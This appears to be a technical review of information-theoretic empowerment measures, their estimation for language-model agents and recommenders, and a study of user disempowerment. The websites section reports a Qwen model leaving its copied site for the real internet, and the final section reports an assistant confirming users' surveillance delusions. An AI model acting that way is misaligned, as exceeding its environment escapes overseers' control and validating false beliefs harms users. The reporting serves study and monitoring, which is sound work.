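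With the board free, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which allows 8³ = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors unlocked, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps or stay in the hall, which allows 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the board free, even though the person can then attain none of their goals and an observer learns nothing about which goal they have. With the doors unlocked, the person can attain every goal, and goal revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits. Counting only final states, as the 2005 definition does, gives the same ranking, with 6 bits for the board and 2.32 bits for the doors. Nothing in this example is random, so the problem can arise even in a perfectly predictable environment.

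The other counterexample compares two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. The first delivers the goal they ask for 90 per cent of the time and neither goal otherwise. The second has crossed wires, so it delivers the goal they did not ask for 90 per cent of the time and neither goal otherwise. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the person's goal from the result just as well. The person's capability for each goal is 0.9 with the first interface and zero with the second, and the lower bound falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

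This result assumes that the person keeps using the swapped interface as if it worked normally. Someone who noticed the pattern could ask for the opposite of what they wanted and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The swap is therefore like the lever with fixed but unknown wiring. POWER, which assumes the best possible policy, is the same for both interfaces. Individual power is lower for the swapped interface only if the model of the person predicts that they will not adapt.

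### How often the measures agree

To compare the measures in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the agent chooses one of eight actions, each of which leads to one of five outcomes with its own random probabilities. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the agent always takes the action most likely to achieve its goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the lower bound 0.274.

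They then compared how the measures rank the 50 states of an environment, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The lower bound ranks these states exactly as individual power does. The middle column below converts τ into the share of pairs of states that two measures rank in the same order.

| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Same state ranked highest |
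|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and lower bound | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and lower bound | 0.581 | 79% | not reported |

The two rankings agreed on the best state much more often than chance would predict. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip, but two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2 per cent of the time. Near misses were also common. On average, the state with the highest lower bound was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and rose when each action's outcome was more predictable.

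The simulation is a favourable test, as they point out, because it contains no useless influence and no crossed wires. It also uses ζ = 1, whereas the disagreement over X and Y depends on a higher exponent. Since each trial lasts one step, the simulation doesn't show how the measures compare when an agent can react to surprises.

The paper is an unreviewed preprint. According to its disclosure, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the text, carried out the derivations and wrote the code under the direction of one author, who later revised the prose. The two counterexamples are small enough to check by hand, but the general proofs would benefit from independent review. The paper also states several limits. The results cover a fixed number of steps in which the person has a single goal, and they assume that everyone can see the full state of the world. All figures except empowerment depend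 on which goals are on the list, and individual power is only as accurate as the model of the person.

For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower bound on goal revelation. It depends on how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how often the same events satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. One could estimate both rates from records of people's interactions with a system. If the rates are 80 and 20 per cent, goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. The bound is the same if the rates are reversed, so anyone using it has to check which rate is higher.

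### Is it better to do without a list of goals?

Defenders of goal-free measures can reply that their measures don't require a list of what a person might want. Such lists are hard to get right. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this distorts the total. If a list replaces "have a cup of tea" with ten goals that differ only in the cup, the measured power of a person who can attain them all rises by 3.3 bits, although the person can't do anything new. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system rewarded for raising individual power could exploit the choice of goals.

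Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list of goals by treating every possible state as a goal, at least in worlds where no two routes lead to the same state. In the example of the switches and doors, however, this again gives useless influence the higher score. The person can reach 64 arrangements of the board in three steps but only five positions in the building, so individual power without discounting would be 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the doors, the same as the open-loop empowerment figures.

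Goal-free measures also require a decision about what matters, because someone has to choose the sensor. If the sensor registers only which room the person is in, the board's empowerment drops to zero while the doors' stays at 3.70 bits. Choosing a sensor takes less knowledge than listing goals, since the designer only has to know that rooms matter and switches do not. It works well if the designer can rule out differences that nobody cares about, such as the position of each dust particle in a room that someone wants clean. But no choice of sensor would expose the interface with crossed wires, because its results are as varied and reliable as those of the working one. Detecting that fault requires knowing what the person was trying to do.

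## How is empowerment estimated in software and language environments?

In a web browser or a conversation, there are far too many possible actions and outcomes to calculate empowerment exactly, so researchers train neural networks to estimate it from records of what agents did and what happened next. Most of these estimates describe the influence an agent had while following one policy, which may be much less than the influence it could have had. Errors in the estimates can also make a controllable environment look random.

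### The exact method and where it fails

The exact method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which corrected the weights in the earlier example of 100 actions. Each round first averages the outcome distributions of all action sequences, weighted by the sequences' current probabilities. For each sequence *a*, the algorithm then calculates *D*(*a*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that sequence's outcome distribution from the average. It multiplies each sequence's probability by 2<sup>*D*(*a*)</sup> and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The algorithm stops when the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold.

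The estimate is the average of *D*(*a*), weighted by the probabilities. The capacity always lies between this estimate and the largest *D*(*a*), so the difference between them is the maximum remaining error in each round. Researchers still use the algorithm where they can. For example, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses it to solve a separate problem for every state.

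The algorithm needs a complete table of how likely each outcome is after each action sequence. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) says it takes roughly *N<sup>n</sup>S*² operations for *N* actions, *n* steps and *S* states. With five actions, five steps and 400 states, that is 500 million operations, which a computer can handle easily. But if the agent's sensor is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, the number of possible readings has 121 digits. Text makes the number of actions unmanageable too, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> different ten-word messages. For a real website, nobody knows the probabilities either.

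### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende, then at Google DeepMind, replaced the table with a decoder. This is a neural network that takes the starting state and the final state as input and gives a probability for each action sequence that might have connected them. The more reliably it can identify the agent's actions from their outcome, the more information the outcome carries about them:

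$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\big]$$

Here *q* is the probability the decoder gives the actions the agent took. The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are correct, and any error in them lowers the right-hand side. Statisticians call the right-hand side a variational lower bound.

A low estimate of empowerment can come from an unreliable switch or a poor decoder, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. For the earlier switch that fails one time in ten, a perfect decoder gives the correct figure of 0.53 bits, while an overconfident decoder that is always 99 per cent sure gives 0.32. For a switch that never fails, the correct figure is one bit, but a decoder that is only 72 per cent sure of the right position also gives 0.53.

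Mohamed and Rezende's method alternates between training the decoder on recent experience and shifting the agent's choices towards action sequences that the decoder can identify. In rooms and mazes with at most 400 states, the estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values. The method also produced sensible behaviour in worlds too large for an exact calculation, such as a maze where the agent learned to block flowing lava with bricks. It has done less well in harder settings. When *Scaling Empowered Agents* applied it to a simulated four-legged robot, the robot hardly moved.

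Decoders remain popular because guessing an action is usually easier than predicting an outcome. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a grid, where only one move leads from a given cell to a given neighbour, but an agent in a central cell could move to any of four neighbours.

### Picking out the real outcome

Contrastive estimators give a network an easier task than working out probabilities. They present it with *K* candidate outcomes, of which one really followed the agent's action and the others come from elsewhere in the records. Training adjusts a score *f* so that the real outcome scores higher than the rest. The most common version, InfoNCE, gives this lower bound on the information between *x* (the situation and action) and *y* (the outcome), where *y*<sub>1</sub> is the real outcome:

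$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

This bound cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub> *K*. The sum in the denominator includes the real outcome's score, so the denominator is at least 1/*K* of the numerator and the fraction is at most *K*. With 256 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 8 bits. An agent that can reliably produce any of 65,536 files has 16 bits of empowerment, but the estimate would still be 8 bits or less. Raising the limit by one bit requires doubling the number of candidates.

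Too few candidates can also lower an estimate well below the cap. With two candidates, a perfectly reliable lamp switch scores half a bit instead of one, because the false candidate matches the real one half the time. With 256 candidates, it scores 0.997 bits.

### EELMA

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted contrastive estimation to agents that read text and respond with text. They released the method, called EELMA, in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It estimates a form of effective empowerment:

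$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[\,I(A_t;\,S_{t+\tau}\mid s_t)\,\big]$$

This is the information that a single action provides about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits under its policy π. The delay τ is random, and longer delays are less likely.

A capable agent with a single fixed goal, like the one in the maze with the cheese, could score zero. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so a capable agent made different choices and ended up in different places from run to run. Their measure therefore has something in common with goal revelation.

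EELMA starts from recorded runs of many turns. From each run it takes an observation, the action that followed and a later observation. A pretrained text encoder converts each of these texts into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network compresses the list to 32 numbers. Two further networks then score how well the later observation fits what came before. One score uses the earlier observation and the action, and the other uses the observation alone. Training adjusts both scores to pick out the real later observation from a batch of 256. The estimate is the average difference between them:

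$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(o_t,a_t;\,o_*) - f(o_t;\,o_*)\big]$$

The difference is large when knowing the action makes the real outcome much easier to pick out. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) had used a similar comparison between two predictors to reward agents in small grid worlds.

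The 8-bit cap on each of the two training objectives matters little here, because the highest average that Song and colleagues list for any model on any website is 0.71 bits. A more serious problem is that EELMA subtracts one lower bound from another, and the difference is not itself a lower bound. The estimates can therefore be too high as well as too low, and some are negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

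### Results in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of two games small enough that they could check its estimates by counting outcomes. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with four disks and three rods, which have 81 possible arrangements. EELMA's estimates ranked the states in much the same order as counting did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

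Estimates were higher in states that offered more options. On the grid, the estimate was lowest when immovable boxes shut the agent in, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was higher when the disks were spread across the rods than when they were all on one.

The estimates also varied with the agent. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a smaller grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents also earned less reward. Their potential influence was the same because the rules had not changed. Song and colleagues calculated this maximum influence with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and found that effective empowerment fell further below it as they added boxes or disks.

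### Results on websites and in customer service

Song and colleagues then used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between this reward and effective empowerment on three of the four sites, but no clear relationship on the fourth, an online shop. They suggest that success there depended on reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

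These correlations cover only four models. Four untied points cannot produce a rank correlation between 0.8 and 1, so Song and colleagues must have used some other set of points, perhaps by counting repeated training runs separately. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. If there were no real relationship, 16 independent points would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. The claim in the conference's lay summary of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance is therefore too strong.

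The choice of reward also matters. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the effective empowerment for the three models with published figures.

| Website | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits | 11.1%, 0.42 bits |
| Reddit (forum) | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits | 4.7%, 0.42 bits |
| Shop administration | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits | 9.3%, 0.36 bits |
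| Shop | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits | 15.5%, 0.50 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest effective empowerment on every site but completed the most tasks only on GitLab. On Reddit and the shop's administration pages, o3 completed more tasks but took more steps, which reduced its discounted reward. Some of the reported correlation may therefore reflect speed. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and each one in the table completed less than a fifth of the tasks on every site, so the results may not carry over to agents that usually succeed.

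Influence unrelated to the task also raised the estimates. On the Reddit tasks, a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the copied site for the real internet in 43 of 106 runs. It performed poorly, but the variety of pages it reached kept its effective empowerment close to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3.

A similar problem appeared in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, larger Qwen models had both higher empowerment and higher rewards. On retail tasks, where all the models failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the smaller ones had higher empowerment. They invented many invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message. The agents therefore influenced what they read next, but this influence was useless, like that of the person flipping switches in the previous section.

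Song and colleagues also looked for the individual actions with the greatest influence. They changed the shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords alone but not statistically significant for usernames.

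The paper suggests using such scores to flag moments when an agent gains access to more than its developers intended. A high score would mark an action for review but would not show that the agent was seeking power, because in this experiment the agent had to log in to do the task. The negative average shows that the estimates for invalid credentials were at least 0.09 bits too low, and several differences between models in the table are smaller than that.

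### Which differences in text count?

On a grid, two outcomes differ if the agent is in different cells, but in text the same state can be described in many ways, and nearly identical sentences can describe very different states. In EELMA, the encoder determines which texts count as different outcomes. For example, "payment sent" and "payment not sent" differ by one word, and if the encoder places them close together, the estimate will miss the agent's influence over the payment. An encoder that responds to adverts or timestamps may treat irrelevant changes as separate outcomes.

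Song and colleagues tested this by having a small language model reword every observation in the two games. They then estimated effective empowerment with EELMA and with simple counting, which treats every new sentence as a new state.

| Method | Grid (bits) | Tower of Hanoi (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original text | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, original text | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 | 0.025 |
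| Counting, reworded text | 0.011 | 0.082 |

EELMA handled the rewording well on the grid, but its estimate fell almost to zero in the Tower of Hanoi, even though valid moves in that game never fail. The main text nevertheless describes EELMA as robust in both games and reports a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits on the reworded Tower of Hanoi. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the average estimate is 0.27 bits below the original count. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error over the same states with the same weights.

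Part of the drop may come from the language model rather than the encoder, because the model sometimes garbled the state. In one published example, it described disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". An agent has less influence over what it reads if the text doesn't reliably show what happened.

The encoder still affects the accuracy of the estimate. In a separate test on the reworded grid, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three encoders, and the smallest encoder had the lowest error. Leaving an encoder unadapted roughly doubled its error. When Song and colleagues tried to retrain the whole encoder, training collapsed.

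### Estimating what an agent could do

In two papers from October 2026, overlapping groups at Berkeley and Princeton try to estimate an agent's maximum influence instead of its influence under its current policy. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that influence under the current policy can be a very weak bound on the maximum.

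*Scaling Empowered Agents* addresses this by training a range of skills, policies much like the options in Gregor and colleagues' method. The more reliably a contrastive classifier can infer which skill the agent used, the higher the empowerment estimate for the starting state. A second policy learns to seek states with high estimates. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, an agent trained this way gathered materials, made tools and built shelters. It unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements without any reward for them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind.

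But high estimates did not always mean useful control. When the outcome included all 42 numbers that describe a simulated robot and a ball, one version of the method learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, the same problem as the robot arm with a million positions within a millimetre. A more flexible classifier made training less stable and the behaviour worse, because it could detect even finer differences. So a weak estimator can miss real influence, but making it more powerful can lead it to reward trivial influence. One remedy was to restrict what counted as an outcome. In Crafter, the outcome included only the agent's inventory, because an agent that could precisely control its own health might value a skill that lowered it.

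Garg and colleagues estimate maximum influence from existing records, without new interaction with the environment. Their method learns 50 skills, which caps the estimate at log<sub>2</sub> 50, or 5.6 bits. It also adds a little noise to the agent's actions, because estimates in continuous worlds require it.

In simulated mazes, the estimates were high at junctions and low in dead ends, and fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random place. Four comparison methods, including an adaptation of EELMA, did not produce comparable maps, and one gave nearly its maximum value everywhere. Nobody could calculate the true values for these worlds, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether the high and low areas were where they expected. This check would not reveal whether all the values were several times too small.

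## Can empowerment be measured when an algorithm stands between a person and the outcome?

Researchers can still calculate empowerment under algorithmic mediation, in which software partly determines the result of a person's action. The software becomes part of the channel between action and result, like the wiring between a switch and a lamp. But software changes more often than wiring, and it can change what a person believes and wants, which channel capacity does not measure.

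### A feed with four choices

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include an assistant in the channel by averaging over what it might do. In their formula, the person and the assistant act at the same moment. A feed usually responds to a request it has already received, so its probabilities must depend on the request too:

$$p(y \mid s, a) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid s, a)\; P(y \mid s, a, r)$$

Here *a* is the person's action in state *s*, *r* is the system's response, π gives the probability of each response, and *P* gives the probability of outcome *y* after the action and response. The person's empowerment is the capacity of the resulting channel from *a* to *y*.

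Suppose an app offers news, sport, music and science. The user picks one, and the outcome is the category that the feed then shows. If the feed obeys, the user has four distinguishable options, or 2 bits. If it shows news to anyone who picks news or science, and sport to anyone who picks sport or music, the user has 1 bit. If it shows the chosen category with probability 0.7 and otherwise one of the other three at random, the capacity is

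$$C = \log_2 4 - h_2(0.3) - 0.3\log_2 3 = 2 - 0.88 - 0.48 = 0.64 \text{ bits}$$

The first deduction is for uncertainty about whether the feed will show the category the person chose, and the second is for uncertainty about which other category will appear if it doesn't.

A feed may also follow a fixed rule that the user does not know, for example because a faulty update has shuffled the labels on the four buttons. The user's objective empowerment is still 2 bits, but if they think all 24 arrangements are equally likely, their subjective empowerment starts at zero. It rises to 1 bit after they try one button, 1.58 bits after two and 2 bits after three, when they can work out the fourth by elimination.

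| How the feed responds | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of seeing the category picked |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 2 | 100% |
| Merges the four choices into two | 1 | 50% |
| Shows a different category 30% of the time | 0.64 | 70% |
| Follows a fixed rule the user does not know | 2 objective, 0 subjective at first | 25% on the first request |

The last column assumes that the user picks each category equally often. Such a user might well prefer the unreliable feed to the one that merges categories, even though the unreliable feed gives them less empowerment. The unreliable feed has higher individual power than the merged one when ζ = 1 (1.49 bits against 1), and slightly lower individual power when ζ = 2, the recommended value (0.97 bits against 1).

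### Predictable people

None of these capacities depends on how predictable the user is. Suppose someone whose feed always shows the category they pick chooses news on 97 mornings out of 100 and each of the other three categories once. Anyone who forecasts news will be right 97 per cent of the time. The user's effective empowerment is only 0.24 bits because they rarely use their other options, but the capacity is still 2 bits because picking music would bring up music.

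The forecast reduces capacity only if the app acts on it. If the app shows news every morning and ignores what the user picks, every choice has the same result and the capacity is zero. The user would still see the category they wanted on 97 mornings out of 100, so a satisfaction survey might not detect the loss. If the app uses the forecast on a random half of mornings and follows the user's pick on the others, the capacity is 0.81 bits. If it shows news first but lets the user switch, the capacity is 2 bits again, provided the outcome is what the user sees after switching.

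Forecasts based on past behaviour also give people some delayed influence. If a feed always shows what the user picked yesterday, today's choice gives them no control over today's feed but 2 bits of control over tomorrow's. An empowerment calculation that covers only one choice can miss most of the user's control in such a system.

### What retraining does

Recommendation models learn from people's clicks, which depend partly on the models themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the mathematics of predictions that change what they predict. People are more likely to watch a video that the platform displays prominently, so recommending a video can help make the prediction that they will watch it come true. Predictions can also make themselves less accurate, as when drivers crowd onto a road that a traffic forecast describes as clear.

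The central idea is a distribution map 𝒟(θ), which gives the data that people produce when a platform uses the model with settings θ. Two kinds of model then deserve separate names. A performatively stable model has the smallest error on the data that it brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error after one allows for the way each alternative would change the data:

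$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})), \qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

For example, suppose a platform forecasts the share of visitors who will click on a video, and displays the video more prominently when the forecast is higher. The share who click is 20 per cent plus half the forecast. If the platform starts with a forecast of 80 per cent, 60 per cent of visitors click. After retraining on that result, the platform forecasts 60 per cent, and 50 per cent click. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 40 per cent, where the forecast equals the share who click.

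According to the survey, Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining settles like this if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β measures how strongly the error's slope depends on the data, and γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. The guarantee requires this factor to be below 1, and in the video example it is one half.

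The platform in the example could reduce its error further by forecasting zero. It would then bury the video, only 20 per cent of visitors would click, and the average squared error would be 0.20 instead of 0.24. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of improvement steering and distinguish it from learning, where the model fits existing behaviour better. So a platform that aims only for accuracy may still have a reason to make people more predictable.

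The survey does not discuss empowerment, but its framework implies that each retrained model can be a new channel. Someone who presses the same button as last month may get a different result because other people have changed their habits. An empowerment figure for a feed therefore needs a model version and a date as well as a horizon. Suppose a feed with four categories shows the one the user chooses in spring, but shows the next one on the list after a summer update. A user who knows the current rule has 2 bits of empowerment in each season. An analyst who pools equal numbers of records from both seasons would calculate only 1 bit, because each choice would appear to lead to either of two categories.

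If retraining converges, a measurement should stay valid for longer. But the convergence result assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour, even if people's tastes and circumstances have changed. A stable model may also leave its users with little control. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models produce never give a reason to change them.

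### How far a platform could steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. For *n* participants, with *f* ranging over the algorithms that the company could use,

$$\text{performative power} = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{f})\big]$$

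Here *z<sub>i</sub>* describes participant *i* under current conditions, *z<sub>i</sub><sup>f</sup>* describes the same participant if the company switched to algorithm *f*, and *d* is the distance between the two descriptions. The investigator chooses what to describe and how to measure the distance. For example, one possible change to a video site's ranking might alter the time that a fifth of viewers spend on political videos by 30 minutes a week and leave everyone else unaffected. The site's performative power would then be at least 6 minutes per viewer per week. Increases and decreases both add to this average, so they do not cancel out.

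The definition takes the largest effect over all possible algorithms, so the measured effect of any one algorithm is a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues therefore suggest using existing studies of how an item's position on the screen affects clicks. They also prove that a company with little performative power can do almost as well by learning from current data as by steering people. In their theoretical market, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can personalise its decisions. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and two companies offering perfect substitutes can be enough to bring it to zero. That last result assumes people can switch freely, which is rarely true of a service that holds years of their data.

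In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the idea to search engines. Their browser extension randomly rearranged search results in the background, and they used tens of thousands of clicks to estimate how much the order alone affects where people go. Randomising the order helps separate the effect of a page's position from that of its quality, which may also attract clicks.

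Performative power measures a company's influence over its users, the reverse of a user's empowerment, and it is an average distance rather than an amount of information. One need not fall as the other rises. A company could obey every request today, giving its users the full 2 bits, and still be able to withdraw that control in its next update. The user's empowerment under the current version does not reflect this dependence, but performative power at least measures the company's ability to change what users do. This comparison is an inference, since Hardt and colleagues do not discuss empowerment.

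### What users could get a recommender to show them

The measures closest to empowerment for recommender systems concern reachability. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) define an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The user might edit old ratings or rate the latest suggestions. A user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items they can reach, and a system's availability is the percentage of items that at least one user can reach.

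Their main results concern a common type of model that describes each user and each film by a list of *d* numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Each film's list is a point in *d*-dimensional space. If the system recommends only the film with the highest predicted rating, the available films are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

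For example, suppose *d* = 2 and four films lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with a fifth at (0.2, 0.2). Unless a user's own numbers are both zero, at least one of the first four has a higher predicted rating than the fifth. So no user can get the fifth film recommended while the other four remain unseen, whatever ratings they give.

Dean and colleagues also show that if every film is available, a user who can change *d* ratings can reach all of them. This requires that the rated films differ enough from each other and that ratings can take any value. A scale of one to five stars may leave some films out of reach.

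Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the measure to systems that choose partly at random. The max reachability of item *i* for user *u* is the highest probability of a recommendation that any permitted action *a* can achieve:

$$\rho^*(u,i) = \max_{a} P(i \text{ is recommended to } u \mid a)$$

Curmei and colleagues use lift to measure how much difference a user's actions can make. They start with max reachability, the highest probability of a recommendation that the user can bring about, and divide it by the ordinary probability of that recommendation. Randomness exposes people to more items, but they cannot control which ones. In tests on film ratings, more random selection raised the average max reachability, while less random selection produced higher lift. The researchers add that a very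 high lift can simply reflect a tiny starting probability.

They also prove that users can be given more reach without making predictions less accurate. They add one number to each film's list, chosen so that all the films lie at the same distance from the origin, which makes every film a corner of the convex shape. Each user's list gets a zero in the new position, so the predicted ratings don't change. Users who can rate enough different films can then reach every film, again if ratings can take any value.

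The largest set of film data contained about a million ratings by 6,040 people. What users could achieve depended considerably on the kind of model. Under a neighbourhood model, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, films with higher average ratings were more available, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This fell only to 0.94 when every user acted in the way most favourable to each film, so users could do little about the bias towards well-rated films even in the best case. Under a model that uses lists of numbers, the same change in users' behaviour reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.57.

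Neither paper calculates channel capacity, but their measures can help estimate it. If the system has no randomness and the outcome is the next recommendation, the user's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of items they can reach, as on the grid. Someone who can reach 64 films out of 1,000 has 6 bits of empowerment.

For a system with randomness, one can add up the max reachability of every item the system might show and take the logarithm. This is individual power with ζ = 1 for a user who wants a particular item and knows the best way to get it. Heitzig and Potham's comparison, described earlier, implies that the user's empowerment cannot exceed this value. For the unreliable feed, the limit is log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.7), or 1.49 bits, while the actual empowerment is 0.64 bits. For a feed that chooses entirely at random, both are zero.

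Reachability describes what the most skilful user could achieve, so it is closer to objective than to subjective empowerment. *SteerEval* (2026) defines steerability as the end user's ability to control a system. Ideally, the system would let people understand how to make changes, support the changes they want and require little effort. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) warns that explaining an algorithm may make people more aware of it without giving them real agency. An explanation would raise subjective empowerment from zero to 2 bits in the example with the shuffled buttons, but it would not increase empowerment if the feed ignored its buttons.

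Newer systems let people type what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) adapts the reachability test to such requests by picking two users at random and measuring how easily the first can get recommendations like the second's. In a demonstration that gave almost all the weight to the request and used no viewing history, a request for films with bad weather returned *The Perfect Storm*, but also *Deep Impact*, which is about a comet.

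*Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to test how well a recommender responds to explicit guidance. This method could help outsiders who can't inspect the model. Its claim that existing evaluations do not address controllability is too strong, given the reachability audits from 2019 and 2021.

### When the system changes beliefs and wants

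All these measures take the person's beliefs and wishes as given. Suppose the obedient feed gradually changes a user's tastes until they want only news. The feed's capacity stays at 2 bits, while the user's effective empowerment falls to zero. Both figures would be the same if the user had tried everything and decided for themselves that they preferred news, so neither can be used to tell manipulation from a settled taste.

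In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They use "empowerment" in a different sense from the information-theoretic literature. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They say this definition concerns outcomes, not capacities.

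One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. The person can still submit a comment for or against the plan, and knows how to do so. On the measures used here, both objective and subjective empowerment over the comment would be one bit, with or without the deception. A false belief would change subjective empowerment only if it concerned what the person's actions do, such as a belief that nobody reads the comments.

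Because someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, and looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. Other software grouped descriptions of the conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

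| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |

In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and appeared to send them with little or no change. In other conversations, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of organised surveillance. Low overall rates can still represent many people. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have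 about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

These rates could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people may never notice the harm or never return to mention it. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. On the other hand, the main evidence that the rating model is accurate is that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The study also covers only one company's assistant, rated by the same company's models, and two of its four authors worked there.

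The message-writing cases are the hardest to assess with channel capacity. An assistant that drafts whatever a user asks for widens the range of messages they can send, so it may well raise their empowerment. But if the user sends every draft unchanged, much of the influence over what they write runs from the assistant to them. Abel and colleagues' plasticity would register some of that influence, but it would also register the assistant's influence on a user who learned something true and acted on it. Telling these two kinds of influence apart requires knowing the user's values, which is why Sharma and colleagues relied on signs such as regret.

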